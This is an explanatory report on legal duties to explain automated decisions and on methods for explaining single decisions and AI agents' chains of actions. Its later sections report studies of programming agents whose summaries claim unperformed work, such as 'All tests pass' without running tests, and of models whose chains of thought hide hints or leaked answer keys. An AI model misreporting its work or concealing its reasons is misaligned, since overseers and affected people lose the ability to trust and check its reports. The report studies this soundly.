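These rules might help Howard more than the others, because they count the assignment of work as a significant decision. But they cover only for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, so a public or charitable hospital would not have to follow them. Businesses can also withhold trade secrets. The law firm Fasken (2026) reports that California has enacted a separate law expanding its regulation of AI at work.

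The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations there can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most of the legal grounds for using personal data, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. They must give people information about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Automatically suspending a driver would therefore not in itself break UK law, but the company would have to tell the driver and provide a person who could reconsider the decision.

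| Rule | What triggers it | What people must be told | Who gets it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | That such decisions happen, their general logic and likely consequences | People whose data the controller collects or obtains, without asking | Usually arrives too early to explain a result |
| GDPR Article 15 | The same decisions, plus a request | How the controller actually used the person's data to reach the result | The person who asks | People have to know whom to ask |
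| GDPR Article 22 | The same decisions | No explanation of its own, but a right to human intervention and to contest in many cases | The person the decision concerns | Stops applying once a human is meaningfully involved |
| AI Act Article 86, from 2 December 2027 | A harmful, significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, on request | Many uses are not on the list |
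| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | A program makes or substantially contributes to a significant decision using personal information | Kinds of information and kinds of decisions | Anyone who reads the privacy policy | Does not explain individual decisions |
| California, from 1 January 2027 | Technology replaces human judgement in listed areas of life | Purpose and workings beforehand; logic and result on request | Consumers, including workers and job applicants | Leaves out public bodies and many smaller organisations |
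| UK, under the 2025 Act | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and how to challenge it | The person the decision concerns | Permits more automation, and the safeguards stop once a human is meaningfully involved |

### Applying the rules to an agent that takes forty steps

All these rules depend on somebody being able to point to a decision. That is easy with a credit score but harder with an AI agent. Suppose a letting agency in the EU tells an agent to find a tenant for a flat, and the agent takes forty steps. It reads sixty applications and, at step 11, requests credit scores. At step 17 it searches the agency's old emails and finds one in which the former landlord of an applicant, Nadia, complains that her flatmate Tom used to pay late. At step 22 it cuts the list to five, without Nadia. At step 36 a manager looks at the five and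 approves one. At step 40 the agent sends the rejections.

The decision about Nadia is best placed at step 22, because nothing after it could have got her the flat. Step 40 only informs her of the outcome. The manager chose a tenant at step 36 without ever seeing Nadia's application, and had no chance to change what happened to her. This counts against an argument the agency might make, that the manager's choice was the real decision and so a human made it. The *SCHUFA* ruling supports looking further back, since the Court there treated an earlier, automated stage as a decision when it largely settled a later one. By the same reasoning, the credit score at step 11 could be a second decision if the agent relied on it heavily. No court appears to have applied the ruling to an agent yet.

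The letting agency must explain step 22 because it is the controller. It chose to use the agent for this purpose, and it still has this duty even though the agent picked its own steps. The credit agency would have to explain the score. The company that built the agent normally handles data on the letting agency's behalf and owes Nadia no explanation, but the letting agency may need its help to find out what happened. Article 86 would give her less, because private renting isn't on the high-risk list. Credit scoring is on the list, so she might at least learn what part the score played once the rules apply.

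Sending Nadia the log of all forty steps would probably not be enough, since the Court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a description of every step is not a concise and intelligible explanation. She needs to know why she was removed from the list. If the reason was Tom's late payments, the letting agency has to tell her, and she can answer that they were his.

Tom is owed much less, because the agent read about him while deciding about someone else. He has no right to an explanation of how it chose a tenant. Under Article 14, the letting agency should tell him that it holds his data, where it got them and what it uses them for, unless this would take disproportionate effort. He can also ask for his data under Article 15, but he has no reason to suspect that a letting agency he has never dealt with has any. If the agent saves a note that he pays late and rejects him when he applies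 for a flat a year later, he would be entitled to an explanation, including of where the note came from.

Regulators have begun to address agents, though so far in general terms. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agentic AI in Brussels in November 2026. LSDI's *GPA 2026*, an Italian report, describes closed sessions with more than 200 representatives from 80 countries. According to a second LSDI article, the resolution, which Canada's privacy commissioner drafted, reaffirms that data protection duties apply to agents and that human oversight matters. The resolution shows that regulators expect companies to apply existing rules to agents, but it doesn't bind companies, change national law, or settle which of an agent's steps counts as the decision.

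The same month, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, addressed a problem closer to Tom's. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers reminded to meet their data protection responsibilities*, William Malcolm (2026) points out that an agent may use the data of people other than its user, for example when it goes through someone's contacts to send invitations. He expects developers to reduce the risks to the wider public as well as to users, and warns that transparency may suffer if people don't learn what they are authorising an agent to do. His practical advice is mostly for users, who can check permissions and limit access, while the people in the contact list cannot. The regulator plans to publish guidance on agents in spring 2027.

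### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Because Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, a company can leave its scope by adding a human reviewer. If the reviewer examines each case, the law is working as intended. But a reviewer who approves everything costs far less. Suppose a company makes 100,000 decisions a year. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take about 16,700 hours, the work of roughly ten full-time employees. At twenty seconds each, it would take about 560 hours, or a third of one employee's year. The affected person receives the same letter in both cases and can't tell which kind of review took place.

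Regulators and courts have tried to remove this advantage by looking at what the reviewer does. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) made the distinction an international concern, and its lead sponsor, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026), expects the distinction to matter more as agents spread. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the Dutch authority and California all ask whether the reviewer has real power to change the result. Under the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance, according to PPC Land, reviewers must also use that power when a case calls for it. California's rules also require reviewers to know how to interpret the system's output.

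The 2026 Uber fine is little help in deciding how much human involvement keeps a decision from counting as automated, because the authority found none. An April 2023 ruling by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal is more useful. It concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court held that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a symbolic act, and treated the decisions as automated. The drivers had to go to court to get this result, and many people would not know to try. A survey by the Dutch authority, cited by PPC Land, found that nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

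The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to list the conditions under which companies may automate decisions, and to make clear that they may do so even where a human could have made the decision. Companies would then have less reason to add a nominal human reviewer, since more of them could automate openly. They would still have a reason to add one if the duty to explain continued to depend on the absence of a human, as it does under the UK's reform, because adding a reviewer could let them avoid that duty.

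Article 86 and the Australian rule avoid the problem by applying whether or not a person signs off. A company that has a manager approve the system's recommendations in bulk must still disclose the system's part in the decision. The drawback is that companies with careful reviewers have to explain as much as companies with none. That seems reasonable, since a reviewer who has understood a case should be able to say what decided it.

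## How a single automated decision is explained

Most laws that require an explanation let the organisation choose its form. A lender that has refused someone a loan could tell her which facts counted most against her, what would have got her accepted, how similar applicants fared, what rule it applied or what steps it followed. It could also let her change the figures on a screen and see the result. An accurate explanation can still mislead her if she takes it as the answer to a different question.

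### A loan application one point short

Suppose a lender's software scores each applicant with this formula and accepts anyone who reaches 12:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of pounds − 2 × missed payments

Irene earns £30,000, which gives her 15 points, and has missed two payments, which takes away 4. Her score is 11, and the software refuses her application. The average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and scores 18.

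### What counted against her

Factor attribution calculates how much each input contributed to a result. It needs Irene's data, the formula and something to compare her with, often the average applicant. Irene scores seven points below average. Her income is £10,000 lower than average, which accounts for five of those points, and she has one more missed payment, which accounts for the other two. She might see a bar chart with a long bar for income and a short one for missed payments, or a letter that gives income as the main reason.

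The division is easy here because the formula only adds and subtracts. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so a missed payment might count for more when income is low. SHAP, a widely used method, in effect introduces the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one moves the result. LIME, another common method, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around a single case. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) warns that such simple approximations can be badly wrong for other cases, and that their estimates of a factor's importance can vary widely even when the model has only one factor.

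The main reason given for a refusal can also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) examines US credit law, which requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal. The official interpretation suggests comparing the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed. Suppose the people who only just passed earn £31,000 on average, have missed one payment and score 13.5. Compared with them, Irene loses half a point for income and two for missed payments. The main reason for her refusal is now her missed payments, although neither her data nor the formula has changed.

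People also tend to read attributions as advice. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed 32 people without technical training paper mock-ups of twelve forms of explanation. The participants imagined using AI to price a house, check their diabetes risk, judge a self-driving car or study for an exam on birds. All of them understood factor attribution intuitively. But when one participant saw that body weight counted for more than exercise, they decided to focus on diet instead of going to the gym every day. The chart showed how much each factor contributed to the prediction, not how much a change in diet or exercise would lower the risk.

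Irene could make a similar mistake by reading the long bar for income as a sign that she earns far too little. An income of £32,000 would have been enough, and so would one fewer missed payment.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives her those figures directly. The lender starts with her data, the formula and the outcome she wanted, and searches for the smallest change that would have produced it:

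minimise d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≥ 12 and x′ ∈ A

Here x is Irene's actual data, x′ is the altered data, f is the scoring formula and d measures the distance between x and x′. A is the set of changes she could realistically make. She then reads a sentence such as "If your income had been £32,000, we would have accepted you."

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* leaves out A and instead minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the desired score. The first term penalises any gap between f(x′) and y′, and the computer raises λ until that gap is small enough.

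Someone has to choose d, because pounds and missed payments have no common scale. The paper suggests dividing each change by the amount that factor typically varies between people, and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median. If it is £8,000 for income and one for missed payments, the extra £2,000 counts as a change of 0.25 and one fewer missed payment counts as a change of 1. The lender would tell Irene about her income, since that is the smaller change. Without the scaling, and with income measured in thousands of pounds, the changes would be 2 and 1, and the lender would tell her about the missed payment instead.

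The effect can be much larger. The paper tests several distance measures on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, college grades and entrance exam scores. For each student, it calculates what values would have led to an average prediction. Under an unscaled measure, the result for a student with a college grade average of 2.7 included an impossible average of 8.4. With the scaling above, the college grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed instead.

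For Irene, the attribution explains why she scored lower than the average applicant, and the counterfactual explains what she would have needed to pass. Neither shows whether her data was correct. If one of the missed payments was her bank's mistake, the attribution still deducts two points for it. The counterfactual shows that removing it would reverse the refusal, but she has to find the mistake herself. The two explanations also don't justify the rule. Irene would need a separate argument to know whether it is fair that the formula treats a missed payment as equivalent to £4,000 of income.

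### When the advice fails

Irene has at least two valid counterfactuals, and the lender may pick one she can't act on. She can't undo a missed payment, for example. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* therefore recommends giving people several different ones. Barocas and colleagues point out that enough counterfactuals would eventually reveal the model, which the lender may want to keep secret.

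A higher income sounds more achievable, but Irene could earn the extra £2,000 in several ways, such as changing jobs, asking for a raise or working longer hours. Suppose the lender also gave points for time with the same employer. A new job would raise her income but restart her time with an employer, so she might reach £32,000 and still fail. If she stayed and waited for a raise, her income and her time with the employer would both increase, and she might need less than £32,000. Barocas and colleagues use this example to show why a change in the data can't simply be read as an instruction.

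*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) found that the lists of important factors lenders commonly send to applicants can give people "reasons without recourse", meaning reasons they can do nothing about. It proposes ranking factors by a responsiveness score, the probability that a person can get the desired result by changing that factor. Suppose Irene could realistically earn £31,000, £32,000, £33,000 or £34,000, each equally likely. Three of the four would get her accepted, so income has a responsiveness score of 75%. Missed payments score zero if she can't change her record.

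For some people, no realistic change would alter the decision. An applicant who earns £24,000 and has missed five payments scores 2, and would need to earn £44,000 to pass. An attribution would still list two reasons, and a counterfactual with no limits on the changes it proposes would still give the £44,000 figure. It would be more honest to tell the applicant that no realistic change would have been enough, and the method of Cheon and colleagues can identify such cases.

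Advice that was correct when given can become wrong if the lender changes its model. If Irene reaches £32,000 a year later but the lender has raised the pass mark to 13, it will refuse her again. Barocas and colleagues list a stable model among the assumptions that make these explanations useful. The lender could reduce the problem by stating how long it will honour its advice, though that would limit its freedom to update the model.

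A lender can also choose an explanation because it looks harmless. Suppose the lender deducts three points from everyone in a certain district. A man there who earns £36,000 and has missed two payments scores 18 − 4 − 3 = 11. The lender can truthfully tell him that £38,000 would have been enough, without mentioning that he would also have passed if he lived outside the district. US credit rules forbid leaving out a principal reason, but according to Barocas and colleagues, the rules don't define "principal reason" well.

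The law school model shows how easily this can happen without any intent to hide something. For the two black students among the five examples, the counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score, which revealed that the model used race. For the three white students, the same model's counterfactual changed only the exam score, so a white student reading it would have had no reason to suspect that race played a part. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* concludes that statistics on large numbers of decisions are likely to be better for finding systematic bias than explanations of individual decisions.

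### Similar cases, rules and the process

The lender could also search its past applications for the ones closest to Irene's and show her what happened to them. She might see that it refused someone with £31,000 and two missed payments but accepted someone with £29,000 and one. Participants in the study by Jin and colleagues found similar cases easy to understand, and one said that reading about a similar person with diabetes "kind of got me in the gut". A similar case makes the prediction more believable but is weak evidence that it is right. Participants became confused when similar cases had different outcomes, although that contrast would help Irene most. Several wanted the cases side by side, with the differences marked. The lender would also have to hide its other customers' identities, and it could pick the cases that make its decision look reasonable.

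A rule can be more informative. The lender's whole formula fits into one sentence: "You need an income of £24,000, plus £4,000 for each missed payment." Irene can use it to work out both of her counterfactuals, and anyone else can check their own case or argue that the rule is unfair. But the rule is this short only because the formula has two inputs. Jin and colleagues found that rules quickly became less appealing as they got longer, while one participant found a short rule too broad to be useful. A decision tree, which is a branching diagram of questions, confused some participants even when it had only two levels. Others thought the rules were instructions that people had given to the AI. That would be true of Irene's lender, but software can also derive rules from a model after it has been trained. Such rules summarise what the model does and may not match it in every case.

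To describe the process, the lender uses its records of how it handled the application. It might tell Irene that her income came from her application form and her missed payments from a credit agency, and that software refused her without human review. This form of explanation is the most likely to show her where a wrong figure came from. But it doesn't explain why those figures led to a refusal, so the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling also requires the company to explain the principles it applied to the person's data.

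Process descriptions often include general information about the system, such as its accuracy or training data. Almost all the participants understood a simple error rate, but many struggled with margins of error, and some misread a chart of the training data. One participant said that overall performance was too general to explain why a self-driving car had slowed down on a particular occasion.

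### Letting people try out changes

With an interactive "what if" tool, Irene could enter different figures and see the new result. A basic version would repeat the problem with changing jobs, because it would let her raise her income while everything else stayed the same. *Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) addresses this with a causal graph, a diagram of which factors affect which others. An expert builds the graph using software that also estimates the strength of each link.

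The user then turns a dial for one factor, and the program recalculates everything that depends on it. In the housing example, a region's distance from the city affects how industrial it is, which affects property tax, which affects house prices. If the user sets the tax by hand, the program fades the links from the factors that normally affect it, because they can no longer change it. The user can also compare two sets of figures, look at similar cases, and check a meter that shows how common a combination of values is in the data.

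Hoque and Mueller tested a version with only the graph on 18 people without machine-learning expertise. Each participant used both the graph and SHAP charts for tasks such as lowering a house price to fit a budget with as few changes as possible. With the graph, they made an average of 3.0 changes to factors that had no effect on the result, compared with 5.7 with SHAP. They did not make significantly fewer changes overall or finish faster, and they did not trust the system more. Participants seem to have learned from the graph which factors mattered without becoming more efficient at reaching the goal.

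All the participants were between 19 and 35, and none was dealing with a decision about their own life. The tool covered only about seven factors, while real systems may use hundreds. The graph can also be wrong, and a user is unlikely to notice. Three experts who tried the tool suggested warning people that a causal link may hold for one task but not in general. A lender may also want to keep its formula secret, and if a tool showed Irene her exact score, she could work out the formula from three well-chosen entries.

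### Which information helps people act

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, asked what people would do with the information in an explanation. They showed nine doctors a mock system that recommends drug doses, and five teachers a mock system that places students in computer science courses. From the interviews, they compiled a catalogue linking 12 kinds of information to 60 actions. Half the actions are mental, such as recognising options or setting expectations. The others involve using the system or doing something outside it, such as consulting a colleague.

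The table applies some of these links to Irene.

| What Irene may want to do | Information that supports this kind of action, according to Mansi and colleagues | In her case |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss the refusal with an adviser | How the person's own data connect to the result | Income accounts for −5 and missed payments for −2 |
| Decide what to change before reapplying | How different data would change the result | £32,000 would have been enough |
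| Decide whether to try another lender | Where the system's data come from and how it uses them | A description of the process |
| Check the decision against an outside standard | Sources that the person already trusts | Consumer law or an industry code |
| Get a wrong figure corrected | How to get help, and what happens after a request | A contact, a procedure and a deadline |

The last row matters most if the lender has made a mistake, but any of the forms of explanation described above could leave it out. Information about getting help was also linked to more actions outside the system than any other kind of information. The participants wanted to know how long a response would take. One doctor expected an answer to a medical question within about 20 minutes, and a teacher said she would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester. Another teacher, told that a system was 95%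 accurate, asked what happened to the other 5% and whether they would know how to correct the result.

Mansi and colleagues call their study formative, and it records what people said they would do, not whether the information worked. The doctors and teachers were also users, who could reject a recommendation. The study did not interview the people affected, who were their patients and students. Irene is in the patients' position and can't overrule the lender's software, so she probably depends even more than a doctor does on knowing who can.

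## How an agent's chain of actions is explained

Irene's lender could explain its refusal by describing her data and the single formula it applied to them. An AI agent reaches its result through a series of actions, and the mistake that matters may have happened several steps earlier.

Suppose a hotel tells an agent to cancel the unpaid bookings for the weekend and inform the guests. Omar booked by phone and paid by bank transfer. On Saturday he arrives and finds he has no room. The receptionist tells him that the system cancels bookings when guests haven't paid. This describes the instruction correctly, but it assumes that Omar hasn't paid, which he disputes. To find out what happened, someone has to check whether the agent looked for his payment, where it looked, and whether it tried to contact him.

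A factor attribution for the cancellation wouldn't answer those questions. It could show which parts of the agent's input text made a cancellation more likely, but not that the agent had never opened the payment records. Counterfactuals are also harder to work out, because what an agent does at one step changes what it sees at the next. If the payment system had been slow to respond, the agent might have tried again, skipped the check or used last week's list, and each choice would have led to different later steps. Agents also change their plans as they work, so a description of an agent's original plan may not match what it did.

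### What an explainable agent must be able to do

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) considers agents that receive instructions, carry them out with little or no contact, and account for their actions afterwards. Its main example is a military robot that takes part in a debriefing after its mission. Langley and colleagues argue that such an agent needs four abilities.

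The agent must be able to explain the choices it made while planning, including which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one. At the hotel, it would explain why it planned to cancel bookings before contacting guests rather than after. It must also report what it did, in as much detail as the listener wants, and relate those actions to its goals and plans. If events departed from the plan, it must explain how they did and how it adapted. On request, it should suggest what would have been better in hindsight, or what it would have done in other circumstances. It must explain all this in familiar terms, such as goals, beliefs and activities.

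These abilities depend on records, so Langley and colleagues want the agent to store the options it considered, its reasons for choosing among them, the actions it took and any unexpected events that made it revise the plan. They had in mind agents that search through possible plans step by step and can save each option as they go. An agent built on a language model may leave no record of the options it passed over. If someone asks about them later, it can still produce a convincing list, but without a record nobody can check whether the list is accurate.

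An agent that follows explicit rules can use the same rules to explain its choices, as Merhout and Inclezan's hospital roster program does. A user can ask, for example, why Howard did not get the day shift on 8 February. The program then draws up the roster again, with the added requirement that Howard work that shift. It looks for penalties in the new roster and turns them into a sentence. In this case, Yanni, who prefers day shifts, would have had to work that night. Howard therefore learns which colleague's preference kept him off the day shift.

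Even this explanation is overstated. The search for the best alternative roster took too long, so the program stopped searching and used the latest roster it had found. The user still reads that "all possible schedules would violate policies", with a note that other schedules might violate different ones. An unfinished search can't establish that, because there may be a roster that gives Howard the day shift and breaks no rule.

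### What to explain before, during and after the work

Jang and Sundar distinguish three types of explanation for agents built on language models. One of them, the action-process explanation, covers which actions the agent takes, in what order, why, and with which tools. They argue that it helps most as a plan that the user can correct before the agent starts, especially when mistakes would have serious consequences. If the hotel manager had read "I will treat bookings without a card payment as unpaid", she could have replied that some guests pay by bank transfer. A running account of every step is less useful. Jang and Sundar observe that ChatGPT's agent mode shows more steps as it works than users can review.

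An uncertainty explanation tells the user what the agent assumed, which sources it relied on and where its result is most likely to be wrong. The agent may not know this in advance, so Jang and Sundar have it give the explanation during or after the work. The user can still step in during the work, if the system lets them, while a later explanation shows them where to look for errors.

A coordination explanation applies when several agents share a task. It describes how they divide the work, whether they rely on the same sources and how they settle disagreements. Jang and Sundar think users should ideally get it before the work starts, so that they can change the agents' roles or add an agent that checks facts. The explanation is meant to stop people from treating agreement between agents as confirmation. If one agent lists the unpaid bookings and another approves the list, both may have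 used the same incomplete records.

Giving users all three at once could overwhelm them, so Jang and Sundar suggest letting users choose which explanations they see and when. Omar isn't a user and has no such choice. The plan protects him only if the manager reads it carefully. A message two days earlier warning him that the hotel would cancel his booking for non-payment would have helped him more, because he knew he had paid.

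### Building an account from the execution trace

Once the agent has acted, the best source for an explanation is usually its execution trace, the time-ordered record of its actions and of what its tools returned. Most people would find a trace too long and technical to read. A language model could summarise it, but the summary might include claims that the trace doesn't support. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a structured report and checking it against the trace before a language model writes anything for the reader.

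The software first converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps. It labels each step as the user's request, text the agent sent to a tool, the tool's output, a note in the agent's own reasoning, an error or the final answer. These labels separate what the agent wrote from what came back from outside.

Next, it splits the goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time. Requirements about different people or things stay separate, so Omar's payment and another guest's payment count as two. The software can list all the requirements at the start or add to them as the agent works. The hotel would need the second option, because the agent doesn't know the guests' names until it opens the bookings.

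For each step, a language model then uses the agent's next action to propose whether the agent treated a requirement as settled. It also looks for evidence that the requirement was in fact settled, which can be internal (the agent's own notes or what it sent to its tools) or external (the tools' replies and other feedback). Every proposal must cite the part of the trace that supports it, and code with fixed rules discards any that cites nothing or the wrong kind of item. An optional check tests whether the cited text implies the requirement.

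That leaves three yes-or-no answers for each requirement, which give eight possible combinations. Fixed rules assign each combination a label.

| Label | Agent acts as if it is settled | Internal evidence | External evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully grounded | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self grounded | Yes | Yes | No |
| Externally grounded | Yes | No | Yes |
| Genuine gap | No | No | No |
| Ungrounded | Yes | No | No |
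| Missed internal evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Missed external evidence | No | No | Yes |
| Missed recognition | No | Yes | Yes |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four as consistent and the last four as mismatches between behaviour and evidence. A genuine gap counts as consistent, even though the task may be unfinished, because the agent has no evidence and doesn't act as if it had any.

In the final stage, a language model writes an account of each step and a short summary. It works only from the checked report and may mention only the requirements, actions and observations in it. The model could still phrase something badly, but it does not have to work out what happened from a raw log.

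### What the guest learns

Suppose the hotel's trace shows that the agent requested the weekend's bookings and received names, dates and booking numbers, but no payment information. It then sent a command to cancel booking 4471, which is Omar's, and the booking system confirmed the cancellation. The agent cancelled several other guests' bookings in the same way and ended with the message "Cancellations complete."

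The requirement that Omar has not paid is ungrounded. The agent treated this as settled when it cancelled his room, but nothing in the trace supports it. The cancellation is externally grounded, because the booking system confirmed it. The agent's command to cancel doesn't prove that the cancellation happened. The requirement to inform Omar is a genuine gap, because the agent sent him nothing and never acted as if it had.

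Omar could then receive an account like this: "The agent cancelled your booking on Thursday at 10:14, and the booking system confirmed the cancellation. There is no record that the agent checked whether you had paid, or that it sent you a message."

This helps him much more than the receptionist's answer. He knows that the dispute is about his payment, so he can show his bank receipt. He also knows that the hotel can't point to a check that contradicts the receipt, and that he didn't overlook an email. The hotel learns that the agent may have cancelled other bookings that guests had paid for, because it treated those guests in the same way.

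The explanation doesn't establish whether Omar paid, and his transfer may have gone to the wrong bank account. Vineis and colleagues designed their method to show how an agent reached its result, not whether the result was correct. The explanation also doesn't show why the agent picked his booking from a list that had no payment details.

The labels also depend on what the agent writes. If it had noted "4471 has not paid" before cancelling, the note would count as internal evidence, and the requirement would change from ungrounded to self grounded. A cancellation command that gave non-payment as the reason would have the same effect. The agent would still not have checked anything, but the method would now class its behaviour as consistent with the evidence. An account for Omar should therefore say when a claim is supported only by the agent's own text.

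The hotel would have to adapt the report before sending it to Omar, because the method organises it around the goal of the person who gave the instruction, which here was to clear unpaid bookings. A person or another program would have to pick out the parts about him and remove the other guests' details.

### How well the trace method works

Vineis and colleagues tested their method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. They built two agents, which each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require several pieces of information. One agent, ReAct, alternated between reasoning and using tools. The other, plan-and-act, repeatedly made a plan, acted on it and reflected on the result. The remaining 116 traces came from TRAIL, a public collection of another agent's attempts at the same GAIA questions. The TRAIL traces mainly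 contain the agent's reasoning and show no explicit calls to outside tools.

When a language model had to write a narrative straight from the trace, it failed to produce one within 20 attempts in 99 cases, or 18.1%. The full method always produced one. These results do not measure whether the narratives were true. Some traces were too long for the free Gemini plan that the researchers used, so a model that accepts longer texts might fail less often.

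The comparison with human annotation is more informative. A person built the structured report by hand for 32 traces from 12 questions. The researchers calculated the share of requirements in the human version that the method had recorded correctly at each step. The method scored 0.90 for ReAct, 0.84 for plan-and-act and 0.64 for TRAIL. A language model that filled in the same kind of report from a single prompt scored 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05.

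Because one wrong detail made a whole entry count as an error, a score of 0.08 doesn't mean that 92% of the report's content was false. Both approaches used the same language model, so the large difference in their scores must come from building the report in stages and checking it. TRAIL's lower score may mean that the method struggles when a trace contains few tool replies, though only eight of the hand-annotated traces came from that collection.

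People also rated 89 narratives. They gave a positive overall rating to 97% of those from the full method and 31% of those that the language model wrote directly from the trace. They considered 73% of the direct narratives sufficiently complete but flatly rejected 46% as unfaithful to the trace, so some narratives seemed to cover everything important and were still wrong.

Vineis and colleagues don't give the raters' backgrounds. For the larger set of traces, they used an AI model as the judge. It also preferred the full method, but it was much more lenient than the human raters. Of the 23 direct narratives that both rated for overall quality, the AI judge approved of 83% and the human raters approved of 22%.

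All the tasks involved answering questions. None of the agents cancelled a booking or made a payment, and the researchers didn't test whether people affected by an agent's action would understand the accounts. The method also can't explain anything that the trace leaves out. If the hotel's agent had checked Omar's payment through a connection that nobody logged, the account would wrongly suggest that the agent hadn't checked it.

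### What agents leave out of their own reports

The hotel could avoid this trouble by asking the agent what it did. Programming agents already end their work with a summary, which developers often read instead of the full log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions containing 355,942 actions.

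On average, a summary referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and the typical summary made four claims, so most of the omissions were unavoidable. The summaries also gave readers little help in working out the rest. A language model that saw only the summary tried to estimate how many actions of each type the agent had taken and scored about 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match. Summaries were only slightly less complete in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's work, so an incomplete summary is not a reliable sign that something went wrong.

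Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared the summaries with the agents' stated plans. Agents abandoned about 28% of their planned steps on average. When they followed the plan, their summaries matched the log well. The further they departed from it, the more closely the order of actions in the summary resembled the plan instead, with a correlation of 0.55. The researchers don't conclude that the agents were deceiving anyone. Language models may tend to write a coherent story, or to use the plan as an outline for the summary.

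This could be a serious problem for Omar. If the agent had planned to check payments, cancel bookings and email guests, its summary might describe all three steps even though it carried out only one. Some of the programming agents made claims like this. One reported "All tests pass" although it had searched the test files without running the tests. Another said it had submitted a proposed code change, but its log contained no command that would have done so.

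The study can't show how often this happens. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, then checked 99 of its judgements by hand. The model accepted 67% of the claims but the human coder accepted only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's estimate of how many claims were false. The figures about plans are more reliable, since a similar check found that about 81% of the planned steps the model extracted were in the text. But they cover only sessions in which the agent stated a plan. All the sessions involved programming, and about 83% used the same product, Claude Code.

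### Whether a chain of thought reveals what drove an action

A language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers or acts, might reveal more than a summary. Because it comes before the action, it could show why the agent picked Omar's booking. To test whether a chain of thought shows the reasons for an answer, researchers often add a misleading hint to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

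Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models released for others to run, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged it 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier tests had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Bigger models were not consistently more faithful, and training mattered more than size.

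The answer a user sees may leave out information that appears in the chain of thought. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. Both contained such words in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. Some hints gave the model information it was not supposed to have, such as a leaked answer key. Models often referred to this information in their reasoning and then gave the answer without saying where it came from.

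These percentages are rough. Young's software searched for keywords such as "professor", "source" or "pattern", so it could miss paraphrases and count keywords in sentences unrelated to the hint. Chains of thought are much longer than answers, which gives more opportunities for accidental matches, so the real difference between the two may be smaller. Young also reports that using a different detection method can change the measured rate of acknowledgement by up to 30 percentage points.

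Planted hints are also artificial, but unfaithful reasoning occurs without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used counterfactual experiments to look for it in more natural settings and found many more cases, including some in which the chain of thought left out important parts of the model's decision.

An incomplete chain of thought can still influence what an agent does. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to check a log for whether a file was locked and decide whether to move it. The researchers replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for the opposite situation. In one set of tests, the agent moved the locked file in 4 pairs of cases when it used its own reasoning, and in 39 when it was given reasoning written for an unlocked file.

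*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found, however, that although agents generally carried out the decisions they had stated, they often failed to draw the right conclusions from their own reasoning. For example, the hotel's agent might write that the list contains no payment information, conclude that Omar hasn't paid, and cancel his room. Its chain of thought would state the decision accurately, and a careful reader would notice that the conclusion doesn't follow.

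It's harder to tell which part of a long chain of thought mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small language models solve maths problems and then restarted them 50 times from each point in their reasoning. They counted a step as important if adding it made the model much more likely to reach its original answer. In one case, a sentence about a possible error in the position of a point raised that probability from about 52% to 94%. An earlier sentence about a possible error in the problem setup sounded just as important but had no effect. AI judges that read the text could only partly identify the important steps.

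Du and colleagues also found fewer important steps when the problems were easier, probably because the models were already close to the answer before they began to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the causal role of a chain of thought to the difficulty of the task. Cancelling a hotel booking is an easy task for an agent, so its written reasoning may have little effect on the result. But findings from maths problems may not apply to how agents handle bookings.

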